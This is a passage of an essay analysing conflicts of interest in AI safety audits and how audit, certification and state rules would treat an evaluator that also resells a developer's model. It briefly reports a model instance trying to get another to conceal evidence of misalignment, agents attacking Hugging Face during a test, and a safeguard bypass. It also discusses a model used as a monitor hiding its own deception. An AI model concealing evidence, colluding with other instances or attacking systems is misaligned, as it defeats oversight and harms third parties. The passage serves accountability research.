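The studies of company audits, credit ratings and inspections took place under rules that AI safety audits mostly lack, and some of their findings probably depend on those rules. For example, fees for other services may do little visible harm at listed companies because the auditors there fear lawsuits and inspections. Such fees could still compromise an AI evaluator that faces neither. Findings that don't depend on accounting law, such as people's reluctance to criticise a colleague's work, should carry over better.

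### The conditions behind the earlier findings

Accounting rules define a misstatement in detail, so an auditor who wants to please a client has to bend a rule or stretch an estimate. AI evaluators have fewer such rules. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports include. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), notes that best-practice documents exist but disclosure norms vary between evaluators. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It covers the conditions of the work, such as time, access and conflicts of interest, but does not define what counts as a safe model.

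In company audits, harm from auditors selling other services seemed easier to find in items that depend on judgement, such as goodwill. The loose standards for AI safety audits therefore probably leave more room for such harm. They also make it harder to prove, because nobody can show that a lenient evaluator broke a rule.

Accounting researchers could also wait for mistakes to surface as restatements or bankruptcies. Some AI failures surface quickly too. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and took some reassurance from the misbehaviour that OpenAI had detected and reported. In July OpenAI ran a hacking test with AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) based on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack gave outsiders something to compare with the June report, though it doesn't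 prove METR wrong, because METR had focused its testing on what the model could do and much less on whether it would misbehave.

Outsiders will often be unable to check an evaluation against the model's later performance, because the developer changes the model after the evaluators leave. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. If that version had later failed, outsiders could not easily have told whether the institute had missed a flaw or OpenAI had introduced one afterwards.

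Liability and inspection are also weaker for AI evaluators. Investors may sue an American auditor that approves false accounts, and the PCAOB can inspect its files. No law requires AI developers to hire outside evaluators, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it, according to NPR. METR warned readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol report not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. The warning is honest, but it would probably also make it harder for anyone who relied on the report to claim damages from METR.

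Brundage and colleagues would fill part of this gap with an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. They would also protect evaluators who act in good faith from some legal risks, provided that they follow best practices. Without that condition, the protection would reduce what evaluators risk by being lenient. In the earlier inequality, an evaluator that nobody inspects or sues has a small q (the chance that someone discovers its leniency) and a small L (the loss it would suffer if discovered). The closest evidence from accounting comes from Bell and colleagues, who found that other services were linked to worse audits at private companies, where auditors probably face less risk of exposure.

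DeAngelo's argument for large auditors also depends on the auditor having many clients, because an auditor that covers up for one client risks losing the rest. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluations from April 2025 to September 2026, including four in partnership with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. An evaluator in this position has few other clients to lose, because there are few frontier developers, and it would lose a large part of its work if it upset either company.

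In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues examined nine audit regimes, including aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and found that industries with few firms and high risks tend to rely more on government auditors. They did not measure which regimes worked best. They describe auditors chosen by the audited firm as lenient because those auditors want to be chosen again. They also note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance from consulting, so public appointment doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

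British law also gives a company auditor the right to inspect the company's books, and a listed company that obstructs its auditor may not get the clean report it needs. An AI developer can refuse an evaluator's request for evidence, choose another evaluator or go without an outside evaluation.

### Permission to work and to publish

If an evaluator takes no money from developers, the left side of the inequality contains access to the next model instead of profit. Access is hard to value in dollars, but an organisation that exists to study unreleased models may value it more than a fee.

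The best evidence that auditors' incentives affect their reports comes from evaluators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they write that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it, though they stand by their conclusions. Their motive was concern for future investigations rather than profit, but it could soften a report in the same way.

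Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models on biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator with less time finds fewer problems, even if it is willing to report all of them.

Contracts can limit what auditors publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published report. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Several developers similarly approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March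 2026)*.

The terms were stricter for a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The summary still reported several vulnerabilities.

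#### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators control over their findings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take trade secrets to rivals. One person said that by 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

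Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it would redact confidential information but was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The sources are anonymous and Anthropic disputes part of the account, but Reuters also saw a contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

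Readers may also need evidence that is a trade secret. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to print only 30 verbatim excerpts from its agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. They had to paraphrase some of the others, so readers can't check those against the original text.

One proposal in the October talks would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would help protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, each could have only one client for embedded work at a time. METR has since taken on work inside both companies, so it doesn't seem to be subject to such a rule as an organisation.

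#### The limits in OpenAI's November agreements

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation takes no payment for its six weeks of work, so it has no fee to lose. It does have donors to consider. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of Anthropic gave 32% of its 2025 revenue, and employees of OpenAI gave 6%. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about such models. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

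Suppose an evaluator finds 80 of 100 serious problems and tells the developer about all 80, but 30 of them concern internal models. With these invented figures, the public can learn of at most 50, however independent the evaluator is. The internal models may also be the most capable, and thus the ones the public knows least about.

Apollo Research may publish two reports, but limits apply to what it can use from conversations with OpenAI employees. NPR reported, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. According to terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

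Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo would look for the records, but it might not have access to them. It would then ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it could not tell them about the monitor. The engineer might also keep quiet, since OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration.

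METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour at OpenAI, but its first assessment covers only one large training run. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

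In response to some of these complaints, OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. One important improvement over the summer's monitoring review is that the new agreements let Apollo Research publicly explain the limits of its work and let Transluce report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain those limits an essential part of the deal.

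All of this makes the effect of commercial ties harder to detect. If a developer removes the same findings from a supplier's report and a non-profit's, the two reports will look equally lenient, and a researcher may conclude that selling other services makes no difference. A large supplier may have more freedom than a non-profit, because a developer that relies on what the supplier sells can't easily exclude it.

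### An auditor that resells the model

Suppose a consultancy audits a developer and also installs the developer's model for other companies. If its audit team finds that the model sometimes leaks confidential documents, the consultancy, like Accenture, could lose some of its own customers by publishing the finding, even if the developer welcomed it.

The original inequality counted only income that the developer could take away. For a reseller, it needs another term:

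(p × a + s) × T > q × (L + s × T)

The new term, s, is the yearly profit the auditor would lose from its other customers. It appears on both sides because those customers would presumably also leave if they learned that the auditor had hidden the problem.

In an invented example, the audit earns $3 million a year (a), an adverse report has a 40% chance of ending it (p), and four years are at stake (T). There is an 8% chance of discovery (q), which would cost the auditor $250 million (L). The consultancy also makes a profit of $300 million a year from installing the model. After an adverse report, customers who bring in a tenth of that profit would abandon the model. The consultancy would keep three-quarters of their business by moving them to another developer's model, so it would lose $7.5 million a year.

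| Situation | Profit at risk from honesty | Expected cost of leniency | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | 0.4 × $3m × 4 = $4.8m | 0.08 × $250m = $20m | Honesty |
| Auditor also resells the model | $4.8m + $7.5m × 4 = $34.8m | 0.08 × $280m = $22.4m | Leniency |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the hidden flaw costs the reseller $200m in damages | $34.8m | $22.4m + $20m = $42.4m | Honesty |
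| The same, but the developer quietly fixes most of the flaw, so the chance of damages falls to 1% | $34.8m | $22.4m + $2m = $24.4m | Leniency |

In the second row, the audit fee accounts for only about 14% of the profit at risk, and the rest comes from companies that the consultancy doesn't audit. Leniency becomes profitable once an adverse report would cost the reseller about $4.1 million a year, which is less than 1.5% of its profit from installing the model.

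The last two rows show why a supplier's own exposure is only a partial safeguard. Once the developer has fixed most of the flaw, the reseller can protect its sales by leaving the flaw out of the public report. Customers are safer than they would have been without an audit, but readers will overrate the developer's testing.

Resale could also bias the consultancy toward an adverse report. If rebuilding the abandoned projects on another model earned it more than $34.8 million, it would profit from such a report even if the finding were exaggerated.

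### A cloud company that certifies what it hosts

In a hypothetical case, a cloud company runs a developer's model on its servers, owns shares in the developer and certifies that the service is safe.

A cloud company that certifies a developer's model first has to decide what the certificate covers. The model's safety depends partly on the cloud company's own work, such as preventing theft of the model and recording who uses it. Without an agreed standard, the cloud company can stop the audit where its own systems begin, or blame the developer for a shared weakness. If an attacker gets in with a stolen password, for instance, the developer may have managed its accounts badly or the cloud company's login system may have been too weak.

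If the audit does include the servers and the team finds a fault there, the team is criticising colleagues, which made auditors less alert to signs of fraud in Joe and Vandervelde's experiment. The finding would also worry customers who use the same servers for payroll or medical records and have never used the model. As with the reseller, the largest loss may come from customers who have nothing to do with the audit.

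If the fault is only in the model, the team has no self-review problem, but an adverse report may still reduce the value of the company's shares and its hosting income. The earlier studies mostly examined payments, so they give little idea of how much a shareholding would affect a report.

No single remedy deals with all of these conflicts. If a separate auditor checked the servers, the company would no longer be reviewing its own work, but it would still own its shares. If it sold the shares, it would still earn money from hosting. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals, and that private auditors handle security and governance under public oversight. A cloud host would be a poor choice to audit security, because it would be checking its own work.

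A cloud company already runs the developer's model on its machines, so letting it test the model may create less risk of a leak than giving another organisation access. That doesn't make the company's certificate credible to outsiders, but its tests could provide useful evidence to an auditor with no stake in the result.

### An auditor that relies on the developer's model

AI evaluations produce more text than people can read. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had done, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models through an API, and OpenAI gave them unusually high usage limits, so at least some of the analysis seems to have run on OpenAI's models. The credits were worth about as much as an audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels. METR's policy allows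 it to accept such credits but not a fee, although an evaluator can come to depend on either.

Whose model an evaluator uses as a judge could matter even if the evaluator gets the model for free. Suppose an evaluator uses a developer's model to check 10,000 of that model's own transcripts and flag any in which it deceived a user. The model flags 200, and the evaluator's staff read only those. If the model fails to flag a certain kind of deception, the staff won't see it, and the evaluator will report a low rate of deception in good faith.

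A model could overlook its own deception for at least three reasons. First, it may favour text that resembles what it would have written. Second, it may share the fault it is checking for, because the training that led it to treat a misleading answer as acceptable also affects its judgement of other answers. This is a self-review problem that doesn't depend on money or loyalty. Third, it may try to conceal the deception. Incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

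A model that gives its own answers high marks is not necessarily biased, since those answers may be better. A test for bias needs cases in which the right verdict is known, and a second judge for comparison. In an invented example, developer A's model catches 70 of 100 known deceptions of its own and 85 of 100 by developer B's model. B's model catches 84 of the deceptions by A's model and 86 of its own, so the two sets are evidently about equally hard to spot. A's model therefore has some weakness when it judges itself. Whether the cause is favouritism or a shared blind spot, an audit in which A's model judged itself would understate its problems.

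The published complaints about the Hugging Face analysis are about its reliability. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Such errors don't show that the agents favoured OpenAI, and a rival's model might have made the same ones. It remains unknown whether favouritism changed any finding, or how large such a bias would be in a typical safety audit.

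An evaluator could have a rival developer's model read the same transcripts, but this might send one developer's secrets to another. The evaluator could avoid that by running an openly available model on its own computers, if such a model is good enough for the work. It can also have people read some of the transcripts the judge did not flag. If 1% of those contained deception, a random sample of 200 would include at least one deceptive transcript about 87% of the time, though the reader would still have to recognise the deception.

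### The case for using suppliers

Anyone who wants to exclude suppliers has to say who would do the audits instead. The whole field consists of a few dozen organisations, according to Andrew Freedman, whose group Fathom promotes laws for independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers. A strict ban on ties might therefore leave independent auditors who lack the expertise to find many problems.

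Knowledge from deployment is also especially useful when time is short. A consultancy that already knows how people get around a developer's safeguards could spend four days testing instead of learning those methods. This knowledge helps less with models still in training.

These are good reasons to use suppliers' staff, but the supplier doesn't have to sign the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and joint teams when a single auditor lacks some of the expertise needed. For example, a reseller could explain what goes wrong in its projects, while an auditor with no sales to protect designs the tests and writes the conclusions. Joe and Vandervelde's results suggest the auditor would have to question the supplier's staff, not just read their files.

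A large consultancy caught covering up a dangerous flaw could lose customers far beyond AI, so its L may be much larger than a small non-profit's. But a large loss deters little if discovery is unlikely. If exposure would cost the firm $1 billion and the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected loss is $10 million, well below the $34.8 million at risk in the reseller example. Contracts that keep the evidence confidential and models that change every few months reduce the chance of discovery.

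The supplier's own exposure is a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on anyone catching the auditor. But a supplier has less to gain from searching thoroughly for dangers that mostly affect people other than its customers, such as help with building a biological weapon.

### Which findings are likely to carry over

The earlier studies did not test AI safety audits, so the grades below are judgements based on these conditions. "Likely to weaken" means that the effect, or the reassurance it offers, is probably smaller for AI safety audits.

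| Earlier finding | Grade for AI safety audits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for other services usually show no clear link with worse audits of listed companies | Likely to weaken | The result comes from auditors who face detailed standards, lawsuits and inspections |
| Harm appears more often where fewer people are watching the auditor | Likely to carry over | Confidential evidence and weak liability make exposure less likely |
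| Hoped-for sales may matter more than past fees | Likely to carry over | Follow-up assessments and commercial partnerships depend on good relations with a few developers |
| Outsiders distrust auditors that sell other services | Likely to carry over | Outsiders can see the ties but often not the evidence |
| People are less sceptical of work by their own firm | Likely to carry over, though it rests on one experiment | The cause lies in loyalty and shared assumptions, not in accounting rules |
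| Tax work can help auditors find tax errors | Likely to weaken | Deployment teaches suppliers about customers' use, but less about training and internal models |
| Large auditors are more honest because they have many clients to lose | Likely to weaken | There are few frontier developers, though a large consultancy could lose customers elsewhere |
| Absorbing unrelated consultants can harm a local audit office | Unknown | AI evaluation teams are new and organised differently |
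| Rating agencies gave companies that bought other services slightly better ratings | Direction likely to carry over; size unknown | Both kinds of report depend on judgement, but AI has no common scale like credit grades |
| Competition makes inspectors more lenient when customers want to pass | Unknown | Developers choose their evaluators, but few evaluators compete and some take no fee |
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks made pollution audits more accurate | Likely to weaken | Qualified evaluators are scarce, developers control access, and a second measurement is harder when models change |

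## What existing independence rules would allow

Independence rules differ in which commercial ties they count. To compare them, suppose that a firm earns $5 million a year from auditing an AI developer and $400 million a year from other customers for deploying that developer's model. The figures are invented, but the arrangement resembles Accenture's with Anthropic. The hypothetical firm also has a partnership agreement with the developer that covers staff training, early access to new models and joint marketing.

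### Rules for financial auditors

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars the auditor of a listed American company from providing that company with certain services: bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management and recruitment, investment services, and legal or other expert work unrelated to the audit. The PCAOB can add to the list. The auditor may sell the company any other service, including tax services, if the company's audit committee approves it in advance.

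The firm in the example provides its $400 million of services to other companies, so section 201 allows them. But the SEC's Rule 2-01 would probably forbid the arrangement, because under that rule an auditor isn't independent if it has a "direct or material indirect business relationship" with the company it audits. A joint marketing agreement fits neither of the rule's exceptions, which are for professional services to the audited company, covered by section 201, and for buying its products as an ordinary consumer.

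The SEC has used this rule in a very similar case. In the 1990s, Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while its consultants installed PeopleSoft's products for other customers and the two companies marketed their work together. In 2004 an SEC administrative judge found that this had compromised the firm's independence and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients for six months. The case would have been harder to prove if Ernst & Young had installed the software with no agreement or joint marketing. It would also be harder to prove a case against a consultancy that installs an AI model anyone can buy, without such ties to its developer.

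The European Union's 2014 audit regulation bans auditors from selling certain services to the listed companies, banks and insurers they audit. The list overlaps heavily with the American one but also includes most tax work, although member states may allow some tax and valuation services that have little effect on the accounts. Once an auditor has sold permitted non-audit services to a company for three years in a row, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the company's average audit fee over those years.

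On an audit fee of $5 million, the cap would be $3.5 million. But the banned list and the cap both cover only services to the "audited entity" and companies in its group, so neither applies to the $400 million. A separate European directive covers business relationships more generally. Its test is whether an objective, reasonable and informed third party would conclude that they compromise the auditor's independence. The example would probably fail that test, though the result would be easier to dispute than a breach of a numerical cap because it depends on judgement.

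The cap also limits the ratio of other fees to audit fees, not the auditor's dependence on the client. Enron's audit fee was $25 million in 2000, so a 70% cap applied to that year alone, instead of a three-year average, would have allowed $17.5 million of other services. Andersen would still have had $42.5 million to lose, instead of $52 million. Marriott's audit cost about $0.9 million, so the cap would have cut its $30 million of other purchases from its auditor to less than $0.7 million. The cap would have restricted Marriott, which did not collapse, far more than Enron. A company can also raise its cap by paying more for the audit.

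### Whether the bans and the cap improved audits

Researchers have found it hard to tell whether these limits worked, because legislators changed several things at once. Sarbanes-Oxley included other changes, described in an earlier section. The European cap came with a rule that makes companies change auditors periodically, and both applied to all affected companies from the same date. If European audits improved after 2016, either rule could be the cause.

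The American limits on some tax services in 2006 offer a better test, because they affected some companies much more than others. Lennox found that companies which cut their purchases heavily had no fewer restatements afterwards than other companies, while Carr and colleagues found better tax estimates. These results are modest evidence that banning a service improves the part of the accounts it related to, but little evidence that a ban makes auditors stricter about everything else.

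### Rules for certification bodies

Certification bodies check whether a company's management system, meaning its policies and procedures, meets a published standard. The international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for these bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. An AI management certificate shows that the developer has suitable procedures for managing AI, but it does not establish that its model is safe.

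ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certification body from offering "management system consultancy", which means helping to set up or run such a system. The ban also covers the rest of the same legal entity and any company the certification body controls, whether or not the customer also wants a certificate. A large consultancy that helps banks write their AI policies therefore could not certify anyone's management system through the same legal entity.

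But deploying a model isn't management system consultancy. For other ties, the standard requires the certification body to identify and reduce threats to its impartiality, including those from finances, contracts and marketing. The body must refuse the work if a relationship poses an "unacceptable threat to impartiality". It makes that judgement first, and the organisation that accredits it can disagree. It's unclear whether the example would pass.

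Article 31 of the EU's AI Act is stricter. It governs notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. A notified body and its senior managers may not be directly involved in the "design, development, marketing or use" of high-risk AI systems, and the article specifically lists consultancy as an activity that could conflict with their independence. A firm that used the developer's model to build high-risk systems for its customers, such as facial recognition software, could not be a notified body for those systems.

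However, Article 31 does not apply to safety audits of general-purpose models, which the Act regulates separately. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent the evaluators of those models should be, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report.

### The Illinois audit law

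In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The corresponding laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The Illinois requirement takes effect in January 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's rules on planning for and reporting catastrophic risks, including whether it followed its own published safety plan.

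The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor "for its services", but the payment may not depend on the results. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so its effect on the example depends on whether the phrase covers sales contracts as well as investments.

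There are good arguments for reading it narrowly, as covering only shares, loans and similar stakes. People would more naturally say that a shareholder has an interest *in* a company and that a supplier has a contract *with* it. The SEC's rules also treat financial relationships and business relationships as separate categories, and Illinois mentioned only the first. And if every profitable contract counted, a firm whose staff paid for the developer's chatbot might be unable to audit the developer, which would rule out a large share of qualified candidates.

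However, the legislature would hardly have needed to say that developers may pay their auditors if "financial interest" meant only shares. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, read the bill as ruling out any financial interest "other than payment for the service". The act also calls for an "independent audit" that follows "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, those standards require independence, so a court could look to accountants' rules on business relationships. But the permission to pay may only introduce the ban on payment that depends on the audit's result, and legislators probably did not mean to adopt a whole body of accounting rules with one phrase.

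The narrow reading fits the wording better, so the act probably allows the $400 million of sales. Even under McDermott's reading, the act might apply only to money that passes between the firm and the developer, such as a commission on each customer, not to what the customers pay. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, so the attorney general's interpretation will matter most until a court rules.

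The clause is strict about shareholdings and applies in both directions. It sets no minimum size, so a cloud company that owned 0.1% of a developer could not audit it, while a consultancy that earned $400 million from the developer's model possibly could. The clause also doesn't mention affiliates, although the act defines the word and uses it to calculate a developer's revenue. A firm might therefore put its auditors in one subsidiary and its shares or its partnership in another. The attorney general could argue that such an audit was not independent, but the certification standard is clearer because it explicitly mentions the rest of the company.

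The fines are small compared with the business at stake. A developer that fails to obtain an independent audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the section on penalties sets no fine for the auditor. The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list the conflicts of everyone who worked on the audit. The developer publishes the report and may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If the report described a commercial partnership, the developer might claim that its terms were a trade secret, but it would have to explain the redaction.

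### California and the White House accord

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations" (SB 813) and the other creates a registry of evaluators (AB 1405), according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The public can use a registry to see who is auditing AI systems, but it excludes a conflicted firm only if independence is a condition of joining. Whether California allows the example therefore depends on how it treats an auditor's other income, which the article doesn't describe. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

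Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September that included a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. Without a definition of "independent", each company can decide for itself whether its auditor qualifies, and a company that had already hired the firm in the example would probably say that the firm does.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and its standard

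The clearest objection to the example comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which has no legal power. The forum consists of twelve research organisations, most of them involved in testing AI. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), states that AI developers should not own or govern their embedded evaluators, that no payment should depend on the findings, and that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers.

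On any ordinary reading, the letter rules out the arrangement, but it doesn't specify how much business is significant. The deployment work in the example brings in 80 times as much as the audit, yet it could look small beside the whole firm's revenue, as it could under Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators. A firm could also argue that its business is with its customers rather than with the developer, though the partnership agreement makes this hard to defend. A limit on the share of the evaluation team's or business unit's income would leave less room for dispute.

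Some signatories have an interest in a strict rule because they run non-profit evaluators that could lose work to consultancies. Transluce's chief executive signed, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance*. Other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious stake in who wins the contracts.

The forum's standard, AEF-1, is more permissive than the forum's letter. It dates from December 2025, nine months before Accenture's appointment. Its rule on control, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For other conflicts, it mainly requires disclosure. A developer doesn't normally control a large consultancy just because the consultancy profits from the developer's model, so AEF-1 would probably allow the example as long as the firm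 disclosed the $400 million.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, shows how an evaluator applies it. It asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests, takes no money for others, and discloses in each public report which arrangement applied. It refuses any funding that depends on the results. Developers can check a report for confidential information before publication but have no right to remove unfavourable findings. These rules are sensible for a small non-profit, whose main temptations are its fee and its access to the next model, but they were not designed for a company with a thousand customers waiting to see whether the model is safe.

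#### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 misses conflicts of interest that other professions have covered for years. AEF-1's checklist has a question on whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

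The rule on control applies only to the developer under evaluation, so a rival developer could control the evaluator without breaking it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the American heart associations that write treatment guidelines, which also count ties to companies with competing products. A panel member with such a tie may speak but not vote. He also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives and friends, doesn't address evaluators' hopes of future access, and doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, an evaluator gives his shares in the developer to his sister, who still works there and offers him a job during the evaluation. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this.

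The criticism of the checklist is convincing, but the standard also contains a general duty to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which a conscientious evaluator would apply to a job offer. METR seems to have done so, since its own list of disclosures is where Bak-Coleman found that a METR employee was discussing a job at Anthropic. But an evaluator that wanted to hide such talks could still answer every specific question truthfully, so the questions should be improved.

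The forum doesn't seem to have published a reply. Bak-Coleman says that people involved contacted him after his first article and pointed him to AEF-1, which became the subject of his second. He expected others to answer that rich donors had moved their shares into charities and that former employees had sold theirs. In the first article, he responds that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that readers would not accept the same arrangement from an oil company. He also quotes a test from METR's conflicts policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew everything would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The firm with $400 million of deployment work would almost certainly fail that test.

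His objections are mostly about staff, owners and donors, because those are the ties non-profits have. Closing every gap he lists would still leave open how much an evaluator may earn from the developer's product.

### How the rules treat the example

| Rule | Decisive words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 201 | Services provided "to that issuer" | Allows it |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | "direct or material indirect business relationship" | Forbids it, because of the partnership |
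| EU banned list and 70% cap | Services to the "audited entity" | Allow it, though the separate third-party test probably would not |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | "unacceptable threat to impartiality" | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | "design, development, marketing or use" | Forbids it for high-risk systems; does not cover audits of general-purpose models |
| Illinois act | "financial interest in the other party" | Unclear; probably allows it |
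| California's two laws | Verification organisations must be "independent" | Unclear |
| White House accord | "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Unclear |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | "other significant commercial business" | Rejects it, but binds nobody |
| AEF-1 | "organizational or financial control" | Probably allows it, with disclosure |

The first three rows apply to financial audits, so for an AI safety audit they are only models that a legislator could copy. No legally binding rule written specifically for frontier AI audits clearly forbids the example. The SEC's business relationship rule would be the most useful to borrow, since it already deals with auditors that profit from selling a client's product to others.

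### When disclosure makes advice worse

Several of these rules rely on disclosure and assume that readers can discount a report once they know the auditor's interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested a similar assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People guessed the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and the researchers disclosed this to only some of the guessers.

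Advisers whose conflict was disclosed suggested higher values than those whose conflict stayed hidden. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so on average disclosure left them worse off and their advisers better off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the jar holds $15 and an adviser with a hidden conflict suggests $20, which the guesser accepts. After disclosure, the adviser suggests $25 and the guesser takes off $3, ending at $22. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, or because they felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the guesser had been warned.

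An auditor has more to lose than a laboratory volunteer, because it signs its report and its readers include regulators and rival evaluators who may have evidence of their own. But it is even harder to work out how much to discount an AI audit than how much to discount advice about a jar of coins. A reader who learns that the auditor has "a commercial relationship" with the developer can't tell whether that means a few software subscriptions or $400 million. Even with the exact sum, the reader would not know which findings the auditor had softened.

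Disclosure can work better when advisers still have time to avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. Requiring evaluators to publish, before their appointment, their income from the developer's products might therefore persuade some firms to choose between the two businesses. The Illinois act calls for disclosing conflicts in the finished report, after the developer has chosen the auditor.

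### What each remedy would remove

The same example shows which temptations each remedy would remove. Suppose the firm keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, so it makes $1 million a year from the audit and $80 million from deployment. An adverse report would put three amounts at risk:

- A 40% chance of losing the audit costs the firm $0.4 million a year on average.
- Customers who bring in 5% of the deployment profit would leave, which costs $4 million a year.
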